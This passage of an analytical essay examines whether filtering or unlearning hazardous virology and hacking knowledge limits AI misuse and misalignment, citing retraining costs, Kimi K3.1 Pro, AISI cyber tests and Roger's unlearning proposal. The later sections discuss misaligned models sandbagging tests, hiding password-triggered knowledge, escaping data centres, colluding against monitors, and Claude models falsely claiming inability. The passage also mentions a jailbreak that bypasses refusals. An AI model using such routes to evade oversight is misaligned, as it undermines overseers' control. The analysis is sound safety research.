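The cost depends on how many calculations the training takes. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations. An H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do up to 989 trillion calculations a second, but training rarely uses all of that capacity. The researchers assumed 34%:

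989 trillion × 0.34 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.21 exaFLOPs per hour

In the most expensive case, a 3-billion-parameter model needed between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs to recover its ability to fill in hidden amino acids. The range is wide because the researchers tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning. At a rental price of $4 an hour, the cost is:

14 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 12 hours, and 12 × $4 = $48

24 ÷ 1.21 ≈ 20 hours, and 20 × $4 = $80

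The study gives $47 to $79, because it doesn't round the hours first. The same conversion gives the costs for smaller models.

| Parameters | ExaFLOPs | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.2–0.4 | About $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 3.4–3.8 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 12–20 | $47–79 |

These figures are for the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover, mostly from viruses that infect bacteria. Proteins from the dangerous pathogens recovered sooner, taking 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $4 to $6, at 650 million parameters. Influenza A had already recovered by the first check. Mutation prediction was also cheaper to restore, at roughly $16 to $23 for the largest model.

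Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the computing power an attacker needs could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. That is possible, but the rise between the two largest sizes may simply reflect that bigger models need more computing power per token. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much per token as the 650-million-parameter one. Multiplying the smaller model's 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 17 to 19, which is within the measured range for the larger model. The attacker may therefore have needed about the same number of tokens for both.

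If the cost kept rising only in proportion to size, retraining a model with 3 trillion parameters would cost between $47,000 and $79,000. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates a thousandfold from a result in protein models, but at that price some amateurs couldn't afford retraining, while any government could.

Restoring the viral ability slightly reduced performance on other proteins, by less than a tenth of what the model gained on viral ones. In further training on laboratory data, the restored model behaved almost exactly like one trained without filtering.

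The largest filtered model recovered some of the ability without any viral data. Fine-tuning it on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning, but the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. EleutherAI's filtered text models, by contrast, had gained nothing in virology from training on Wikipedia. The difference would make sense if a protein model mostly needs training in predicting the effects of mutations, which any protein can provide, whereas a text model lacks particular facts.

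Maiwald and colleagues made a similar estimate for the text models in "Deep Ignorance". They read EleutherAI's figure of 17 hours on two chips as covering four fine-tuning runs, or 8.5 chip-hours each. They rounded this up to ten and, at $5 per chip-hour, put the cost of one run at about $50. If a single run had taken all 34 chip-hours, it would have cost $170, which is still a small sum. Both figures are for the attack EleutherAI ran, after which its filtered models still performed somewhat worse than the unfiltered one.

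The price covers only chip rental. Maiwald and colleagues point out that a suitable set of documents may not be available, and that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model. For proteins, most of the relevant data is already public. The lack of skill may also matter less over time, because an amateur who could not have written the training code in 2024 can now ask an AI agent to write it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that language models can help people remove the safeguards from open biological models, and describes filtering as a way to slow or deter attackers rather than block them.

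### Controlling the data instead

If retraining is this cheap, it may be better to protect the data than the model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting access to the most dangerous biological data before AI developers can get it. More than 100 researchers had endorsed some form of data control at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on rules for genetic engineering.

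The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals jump between species, survive in the environment or avoid detection |
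| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment |
| BDL-4 | What makes altered versions of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones |

BDL-0 data would stay completely open. Restrictions would tighten at each higher level and apply only to newly created data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes the proposal: "Responsible governance and scientific progress are not contradictions". Governments would also lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, since sharing data quickly can save lives.

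For the more sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments. A scientist sends code to run on a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already use a system like this, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records. A scientist could train a model inside such an environment but could not take away its weights if the training data were highly hazardous. For data that scientists can download, the proposal includes measures such as logs of who opened what, hidden marks that identify the source of a leak, and decoy files that reveal an intruder.

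The protein results partly support this approach. At 650 million parameters, filtering mostly affected the virus families it removed. Training on related families did not make up for a missing one, so an attacker would probably need data on the family of interest. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest that good control of the data would make open release safer, because attackers would have less to fine-tune models on.

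The main weakness of the proposal to control new data is that much of the existing data is already public. Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on public genomes, and Maiwald and colleagues used public protein data, so the controls would not have stopped either group. The proposal is more useful for data from experiments that nobody has done yet, especially those that link changes in a virus to how well it spreads.

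It also depends on an assumption that Bloomfield and colleagues say needs more testing. They expect data from such experiments to be more dangerous than bare genetic sequences, because these reveal little about how a virus behaves in the body. But several existing models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models get good enough at this, the public data may be sufficient, and the levels would need revising.

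### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried removal on a far larger model. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it had reduced the model's hacking ability before releasing the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general programming material.

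Moonshot had not set out to train a model that could hack, but it noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning.

Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by comparing the released model with a version trained on the full data. In its test, the model gets a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to make the program run code that the model supplies. The targets include the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use.

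| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still scored 47.7 percentage points higher than K3, compared with 57.2 points without the removal, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, notes that the released model is far ahead of its predecessor. Its score of 81% is too high to support an inability argument.

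The effect may have been small partly because Moonshot filtered the data only after K3's original pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks. In this respect, K3.1 Pro is a weaker test of filtering than EleutherAI's models, which never saw the removed papers.

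Hacking may also be harder to filter out than virology. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot deliberately kept its programming data. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. A model that good at programming can probably work out much of what the security material would have taught it. Barez and colleagues had warned that unlearned models could rebuild knowledge in this way.

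Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Maier reports its claim that closed models available for at least three months were still ahead. It also argued that open models help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. The comparison with closed models is an argument about how much the release adds to what attackers already have. It could be right even though the model is dangerous, but it gets weaker if every developer measures itself against the others and all of them keep improving. A closed model's owner can also block a hacker's requests, so a slightly less capable open model may be more useful to the hacker.

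Moonshot has left out much of what outsiders would need to judge the filter. The test is in-house, and Maier found no details of the training data in the announcement, so it is unclear how much material Moonshot removed, how it chose what to remove, or how much security text got through. Maier also mentions no attempt to close the gap of less than ten points by fine-tuning, an obvious thing for users of an open model to try.

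*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) provides some outside evidence about the predecessor. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and gives credit for partial progress. K3 never got as far as running code of its choosing, while the best models did so on about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts.

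K3 solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test, which required it to run code of its choosing, but it did not do this for any of the flaws in ExploitBench. Moonshot's tasks must therefore be easier for K3 in some way, perhaps because of the hints or the kind of software. K3.1 Pro's 81% could correspond to a much lower score on ExploitBench, and the filter's effect could also be much smaller there. Repeating the government test on K3.1 Pro, with and without the cuts, would be far more informative than either result alone.

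Outsiders have tested K3.1 Pro's refusals since the weights came out. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model refuses nearly all direct requests for help with an attack, but that a simple trick almost always gets past the refusals. An attacker can therefore use whatever hacking ability the filter left behind, though the result doesn't show whether the filter worked.

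### Developers that tested or described their own filters

OpenAI filtered hazardous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested what an attacker could achieve by retraining the models. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a threat and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises.

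The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open models, but it was not far ahead of them. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to publish the weights.

For an open model, this is better evidence than a test of the released version. Letting the model browse also addressed the objection that an attacker could look up what the filter had removed. But the study compared gpt-oss with other models, not with an unfiltered copy of itself, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributed. The model may have fallen short of o3 mainly because it was generally less capable. If so, a stronger model with the same filter could fail the same test, and open models have become much stronger since 2025.

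Other companies have given less detail. Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples of production models with filtered training data. Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 says in general terms that the filtering is meant to reduce unsafe output and remove personal and other sensitive information. A filter like that might remove a bomb recipe from a web forum but keep a journal article on how a virus spreads, because the article contains nothing offensive or private.

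Anthropic's clearest published evidence on filtering is still Chen and colleagues' experiment, which doesn't show what the company removes from the training data for the Claude models it sells. However much it filters that data, Anthropic still relies on classifiers to block dangerous requests.

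## Can a model regain removed knowledge without being retrained?

Retraining a model requires access to its weights, suitable data and some skill. An attacker may not need to retrain it, because a model can also use knowledge that isn't stored in its weights. It might read the missing material in its prompt, infer it from the training data that filtering left in, or solve the problem from scratch. All of these depend on general ability, which developers are trying to improve.

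### Reading the answer

EleutherAI tested how well its filtered models could use hazardous biology information supplied in the prompt. It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the papers in Li and colleagues' forget set. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could answer without the abstract, while non-experts would struggle without it but find the answer easily with it. EleutherAI tested each model "closed book", with only the questions, and "open book", with the abstracts as well.

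The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered model. Models with circuit breaking often failed to pick out an answer that was in the prompt, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes hazardous text. But when EleutherAI fine-tuned the models before giving them the abstracts, none of the defences worked. This is probably because fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and the abstracts then supplied what the filter had removed.

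This test was easy by design, since each answer was in a single short passage. It shows that a filtered model can look up a fact, which is much easier than working through fifty conflicting papers. But EleutherAI's models were small and had no training as assistants or agents, so a leading model should be far better at using what it reads.

For a closed model, the same weakness could be useful. EleutherAI suggests that a company could leave dual-use knowledge out of the weights and connect the model to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. A vaccine laboratory could then use the same model as everyone else, but with access to the database. A company would not have this control over an open model, because anyone can give it the documents.

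### Why perfect removal would not prevent this

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that no removal method can solve this problem. Their argument rests on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task or idea from its prompt. They illustrate it with animals. Suppose a model understands a few basic features, such as ears, eyes, tails, size, stripes and galloping. It also has three concepts that combine them:

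- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Even if a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model, the model can reason about tigers again once a user writes in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big" and "striped" too, but then the model couldn't reason about zebras.

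At best, unlearning produces a model equivalent to one that never saw the forget set, and even that model could learn about tigers from the prompt. The objection therefore applies equally to filtering training data. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to screen prompts and replies. They expect screening to have limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. Refusals can also leak information, since refusing to explain a particular recipe suggests that the recipe is dangerous.

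The paper offers an argument but no experiments, and its tiger example makes the attack look easy because anyone who can define a tiger already knows what one is. The argument is more worrying when users can supply details they don't understand, by pasting in papers or letting the model search.

### Does the model add anything to the search tool?

EleutherAI replied in 2025 that an attacker could use the search tool directly, so the model would add little. O'Brien, who led the filtering work, now thinks this argument understated the risk.

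The laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had seemed to support the reply, since access to leading models made little difference to how many novices completed the core tasks. But in November 2026, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published a new analysis of the trial's records that changes how one should interpret the result.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and then join them in the laboratory. In the group with models, 60 people asked for materials, and the original study counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle, but many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the participants' notebooks, 27 of the 60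 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method to join them.

That leaves 29 people whose plan could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on step was 12 of 29 (41%), not 12 of 56 (21%). The higher figure may somewhat overstate novices' ability, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful. Even so, choosing the pieces needed no laboratory skill, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better.

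The trial therefore only weakly supports EleutherAI's reply. The models may have added little because their advice was often wrong, a problem developers are fixing. In the trial of computer-based biology tasks, novices with models had already done far better on the human-pathogen test than novices with only the internet. Both groups could search for the same published facts, but the people without a model were much worse at finding or applying them.

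Some of this advantage would probably remain after filtering, since reading and combining sources are general abilities that a filter is meant to leave intact. EleutherAI's reply seems right about looking up a single fact, but it is much less convincing about an agent that can read hundreds of papers, notice where they conflict and turn the result into a working program.

### Inferring what the filter left out

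A model may also infer facts that none of its training documents state. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on data that only hinted at a fact. One set of documents gave the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. After training, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, although no document had named it.

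Distances to a few known cities can be enough to identify an unnamed one. Only Paris, among major cities, is about 340 kilometres from London, 880 from Berlin and 1,050 from Madrid. The 2024 result surprised people because the model made the connection during training, without writing out any reasoning. In some cases the model succeeded this way but failed when given the same kind of examples in its prompt. GPT-4 was better at this kind of inference than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

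*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extended the finding by training GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots and then showing it sample replies. The model could sometimes use the descriptions to work out which chatbot had written the replies. The paper also discusses evidence that models learn more from sources that have proved reliable than from other sources. If so, a capable model may discount false facts that a developer plants in place of hazardous ones.

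A model trained on filtered data could still infer a hazardous fact by combining many harmless documents, but only if those documents determine the fact. Three distances to known places are enough to identify a city, but no amount of information about other people reveals a randomly chosen birth year, which is why Deeb and Roger used birth years in their tests.

Much of virology is hard to infer from general biology, and researchers usually learn how a particular change affects a virus by doing an experiment. EleutherAI's results are consistent with this. Its filtered models had trained on plenty of ordinary science, yet they scored at about chance on the hazardous questions when they couldn't see the answer options. Future models will probably be able to infer more. Larger models may be better at it, and specialised protein models already predict some effects of mutations from sequences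 alone.

### Breaking into a network nobody had described

A model that can run its own experiments can learn more than what can be inferred from its training documents. The best evidence comes from hacking. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest practice network AISI had built.

Earlier practice networks contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this one had stronger security and no planted weakness. AISI worked on it for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

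| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Broke in on all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Broke in on all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never broke in | – | – |

No training document could have described a route through this network, because it was new and its builders didn't know of one. The models must have drawn on a great deal of published security knowledge, but they had to find the route themselves. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier practice networks.

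The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A defended network might have been considerably harder to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the older Astra model, reports scores of 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

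These caveats matter more for judging how dangerous the models are in practice than for judging whether removal works, because a head start and a lack of defenders don't explain how a model discovers flaws that nobody planted.

One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level of dangerous hacking ability is to find and exploit zero-day flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Zero-days are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A filter can remove descriptions of known flaws, but not of flaws that nobody has described yet. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached this level.

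### Is hacking knowledge or skill?

Nobody has published a comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with a version trained without security material, so the Zero Energy result doesn't show how much the model relied on that material. Other results suggest that specific knowledge helps but isn't essential.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Part of the difference may come from memory, because the older flaws had been public for longer and people had written about them. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. But the model still exploited 39% of them, which suggests it has considerable skill even when memory is of little use.

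In Moonshot's experiment, removing security data only modestly lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score, which also suggests that hacking and software engineering share a skill. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the best available model in both software engineering and cybersecurity. A shared skill would explain this, but so might better training overall.

Hacking is also unusually easy to learn by trial and error. A model can try an input, see at once whether the program crashes, and try again thousands of times. It can also often learn about its target by examining it, so removing facts about a server's operating system, which Clymer and colleagues had suggested a hacker may need, might not prevent an attack. To keep a model from hacking, a developer would probably have to make it worse at understanding programs, an ability customers pay for.

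### Rebuilding a biological tool from its abstract

Some work in biology also resembles programming. Some developers of biological AI tools publish a paper but keep the code and weights private, either to make money or to prevent misuse. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of AISI and SecureBio, tested whether AI agents could rebuild such tools anyway.

Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics chip and no internet access. It received the data used to train the original tool, along with either the abstract of the paper or the whole paper. The researchers then scored the rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's performance on one measure. They used three tools:

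- A closed tool for designing molecules, which the study doesn't name.
- ProteinMPNN, which proposes an amino acid sequence to fit a given protein shape.
- RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures and is the most complex of the three.

All four agents matched the closed tool, with average scores between 99% and 102%, at about $13 per attempt. The table shows their average scores on ProteinMPNN over three attempts.

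| Agent | Abstract only | Full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% |

The full paper added only five to nine percentage points, so publishing just the abstract would have given a developer little protection. Muthupandiyan and colleagues think the agent scored above 100% because it concentrated on the one measure being scored, which the original developers had less reason to do. Such scores don't mean that it built a better tool overall.

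Memorization may explain some of the agents' success. ProteinMPNN's paper and code have been public since 2022, and the researchers found moderate evidence that agents had memorized parts of them. A developer could in principle filter both out of the training data. Memorization is a less likely explanation for the success with the closed tool, because its code had not been released, though its paper was public.

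None of the agents clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. Claude Opus 5 scored 60% on its best attempt, but almost none of its proteins contained a beta sheet, a common structural element found in 98 of the original tool's 100 proteins. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% by storing known protein structures and returning near-copies of them instead of rebuilding the tool.

AISI warns in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that this kind of reverse engineering could undermine safeguards against misuse. GovAI explains that biosecurity researchers used to treat language models and biological models as separate risks, because language models made existing knowledge available to novices while biological models helped experts do new things. An agent that can train a biological model links the two risks. An attacker may not need to repair a protein model that has gaps in virology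 if an agent can train a replacement without them.

The agents in the study received the training data, though, and obtaining it would probably have been a large part of the work. This gives some support to Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal to restrict the most dangerous new data. The two tools the agents rebuilt also took little computing power to train, and a large model would need far more than one chip can supply in 12 hours.

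### Where facts matter most

EleutherAI suspects that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. Virology fits this description well. Its hazardous details appear in a limited number of papers. Many of these details are experimental results that a model can't deduce, and checking a guess takes a laboratory and often weeks of work.

Hacking is a poor fit for knowledge removal because the underlying skill comes from ordinary programming, which makes up a large part of the training data, and because a model can check its guesses in seconds. Building biological AI tools is closer to hacking than to virology, at least for someone who has the data, because it is mostly programming and a computer can test much of the result.

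Chemistry is probably somewhere in between. Some of what an attacker needs is specific, but a chemist can also work out a good deal from general rules. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a model with enough ordinary chemistry could reconstruct forbidden knowledge once a user described what they wanted. They didn't test this, and experiments on removal have mostly dealt with biology and cybersecurity, so where chemistry falls is largely a guess.

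Even in virology, filtering offers little protection for a fact that anyone can find and paste into a prompt. It helps most with results that are hard to find elsewhere, and against attackers who wouldn't know which papers to look for. But an agent that searches the literature well could find those papers for them, even if its developer had filtered every one out of its training data.

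## Does removing weapons knowledge also protect against a misaligned model?

Removing weapons knowledge may also protect against a misaligned model, because removal doesn't depend on knowing the model's goals. Testers have no reliable way to find out what those goals are, but they can at least check what the model knows.

Fabien Roger makes this argument at length in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024). He published it alongside the retraining test that he and Deeb designed to check whether facts had actually been removed from a model's weights.

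### What Roger would take away

Roger treats the misuse case as straightforward and spends more time on what to remove from a model that might try to take power from people. He is writing about the first AI systems capable enough to transform society, which he expects to be both very useful and very dangerous.

Some information would be very hard for such a model to rediscover. Roger includes virology and most facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it and where that company stands in international politics. A model can't deduce the name of the company's head of security, for example, however well it reasons.

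Given enough time, a model could probably work out other information for itself, such as how a misaligned AI might gain power, why it might pretend to share its developers' aims, and the known kinds of software flaw, persuasion technique and jailbreak. Roger would remove this information too, as long as somebody monitors the model's written reasoning. This is presumably because a model that has to invent a deception from scratch may do so in writing, where the monitor can see it. The protection weakens as models learn to solve hard problems without writing out the steps.

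Planning a takeover would be harder for a model that had never read a description of one and didn't know which of its thoughts people could see. Roger also imagines a model that has learned about many software flaws, 90% of them fake. If it tried to hack its way out of a data centre, it would probably pick a fake flaw and give itself away. If the escape needed three different flaws, the chance that all three were real would be one in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

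That figure assumes the model can't test the flaws somewhere safe first. An agent with its own computer could often install a copy of the target software and find out which flaws work. Planting false biology documents also gave EleutherAI no convincing advantage over filtering. Roger adds that users might believe the fabricated facts, and that a company that deceives its models might find it harder to make them credible promises, such as a promise to pay them for cooperating.

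Roger's main practical claim is that the retraining test makes removal fairly easy to check. He thinks other ways of limiting what a model can use, such as classifiers that monitor its activations for signs of a takeover attempt, are harder to evaluate. But he and Deeb had just found that no method they tried removed much of the information from the weights, so in 2024 this was a reason to develop a method that could.

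Roger also expects removal to become less protective as models get better at rediscovering what developers removed. Removal can't stop a model from using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose, and he doesn't think it would reduce the risk from a radically superintelligent AI.

### Could a model notice what is missing?

One reader of Roger's post wondered whether the retraining test was too strict. Even if someone perfectly removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, the gap left behind might be so distinctive that the model could fill in the rest after a little training on the books.

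Roger replied that a hole like that would still worry him, because a misaligned model might notice the pattern left by the removal and use it to answer questions about Harry Potter. If the developer had replaced every fact with its opposite, the model would only have to reverse its answers. This seems a good reason to keep the test strict. It is also a reason to prefer filtering the training data over editing a finished model, because a model that never learned a subject has no such pattern to exploit, although it may still infer something from related subjects.

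A misaligned model could also deliberately underperform on the tests meant to show inability. Even a model with no such intention can misstate its abilities. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude models sometimes claimed to be unable to do a harmful version of a task they could otherwise perform. This may have been an indirect way of refusing, but a tester who believed the claim would wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability.

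Roger thinks his test should be relatively robust to a model deliberately failing, because the retraining pushes the model to answer as well as it can. But if a developer found a way to make models resist fine-tuning, a model could appear to have forgotten some hazardous facts and still produce them whenever a prompt contained a secret password. Retraining would fail to bring out these facts, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the weights no longer contained them.

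Protecting against misuse conflicts here with protecting against misalignment. The developer of an open-weight model wants retraining to fail, because an attacker might try it, while a tester looking for hidden knowledge needs it to work. Roger expects it to work, since he considers lasting resistance to fine-tuning hopeless against someone with full access and decent resources. That would be bad for open models but would keep his test useful.

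### What the attacker can reach

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, and experiments on filtered models suggest that this can cost less than a hundred dollars. A misaligned model usually runs on its developer's computers and can't change its own weights unless someone has given it access to the training system. Even suppressed knowledge may therefore stay inaccessible to the model for longer than to a human attacker. Łucki and colleagues restored much of a model's lost biology knowledge by adding a string of characters to the prompt, but they needed access to the weights to find that string.

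A misaligned model can recover removed knowledge more easily with each tool it gets. A chatbot with no internet connection has only its weights and the conversation. A research agent inside an AI company may be able to search the literature, run code and start training jobs, which would let it find the papers filtered out of its training data or train another model on them. Removal then protects only if restrictions on those tools keep the model from recovering the knowledge. A developer worried about misalignment therefore has to consider filtering and tool access together, and may do better to withhold internet access from a filtered model than to filter more aggressively.

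The benefit of removing knowledge also depends on what other developers do. Shah and colleagues point out that if only some developers adopt safeguards against misuse, an attacker can switch to a less secure system. Removing virology from one model may therefore do little to stop a terrorist. The danger from a misaligned model comes from the model itself, so its developer can reduce it without waiting for anyone else. But this advantage disappears if the model can go online and query another developer's unfiltered model.

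Hacking knowledge matters especially here because many plans for containing an untrusted model rely on computer security. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, suggested that models with less of this knowledge would be easier to control. He hoped developers could remove it without making models worse at ordinary software engineering, and thought this was worth studying even if it proved difficult. A commenter wanted to filter out all programming, but doubted that any company would agree, since programming is one of the main reasons people pay for these models. In Moonshot's later attempt, Kimi K3.1 Pro kept its programming ability and most of its hacking ability, which suggests that the commenter's doubts were well founded.

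### Closing one route among several

A safety case about misuse can focus on a few weapons and on how much the model would help someone make or use them. If neither a would-be poisoner nor the model knows the necessary chemistry, the model's skill at writing persuasive emails hardly matters. A safety case about misalignment has to cover every serious route to catastrophe, because a model that can't use one route may use another.

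Suppose a misaligned model makes one attempt to cause a catastrophe, with a 5% chance of success using a pathogen, 4% by hacking and 3% by manipulating the people who run its company. If it picks the method most likely to succeed, removing its knowledge of pathogens would lower the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 4%, because the model would switch to hacking.

Now suppose the danger comes from three groups of people instead, each committed to one of those methods and with the same chances of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

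1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97) ≈ 11.5%

Without the pathogen route, it is:

1 − (0.96 × 0.97) ≈ 6.9%

Removing the same knowledge lowers the risk by one percentage point in the first case and by more than four in the second. Human attackers can also change their plans, and the difference would shrink if they did.

The result for the misaligned model depends heavily on how likely the other routes are to succeed. If hacking and manipulation each had only a 0.5% chance of success, removing the pathogen route would cut the danger by nine-tenths. People who think an engineered pandemic is by far the easiest way for an AI to cause a catastrophe therefore have good reason to value removal as a protection against misalignment. Those who expect an AI to gain power gradually, through the work people give it, have much less reason to value it.

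Developers are unlikely to close all the routes by the same means. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss the "safety tax", which is what a developer gives up to make a system safe. They point out that AI systems from 2010 couldn't cause a catastrophe, but that building only 2010-level AI isn't a workable safety plan because the tax is far too high. Most customers would barely notice the loss of advanced virology, but a model that couldn't program, persuade or plan would be much closer to 2010-level AI.

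In April 2025 Shah and colleagues thought inability was still a suitable argument against misalignment, but warned that it "may stop applying soon". They consider removing dangerous abilities when they discuss misuse, and note that it had proved technically difficult and might damage too many beneficial uses. Their defence against misalignment begins with better supervision of what models do during training, followed by monitoring and restricted access in case the training fails. Those measures don't depend on listing every route to harm in advance, but the supervisors may not understand what they see.

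### The model that keeps the knowledge

Releasing a model without the hazardous knowledge to the public and a full model to approved customers is a reasonable defense against misuse, but a misaligned full model would still have the knowledge. Checking a laboratory's credentials doesn't show whether the model is misaligned, and the full model may work alongside people and equipment that could put its knowledge to use. Limiting what each customer may use the model for would help somewhat, because it also limits what the model can access. Even against misuse, Roger doubts that companies can vet people well enough in most cases. They can rarely tell whether an account belongs to a student or a professional hacker, and their own employees might misuse a model.

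Roger's plan also has exceptions. An AI that does security work needs knowledge of software flaws, and one that studies deceptive AI needs knowledge of how deception might work. The jobs of these systems also bring them closest to a company's defences. For example, a security model that reviews a monitoring system's code could use its knowledge of how such systems fail to make that one fail.

His answer is to give each model only the knowledge its job requires. A developer could train a basic model without specialist knowledge and then train copies of it on different subjects, so that the security model lacks virology knowledge and the virology model has little knowledge of hacking. No single copy would have every route to causing harm. This is better than giving all approved users one full model, but it assumes the copies don't help one another. Shah and colleagues raise a similar concern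 about monitoring, since an AI meant to report another's bad behaviour might also be misaligned and not report it.

### Changing what a model tends to do

Removing virology knowledge changes what a model can do, but it gives no reason to expect that the model's aims, or its disposition to act on them, will be better. Filtering can also affect disposition, but it seems to do so differently.

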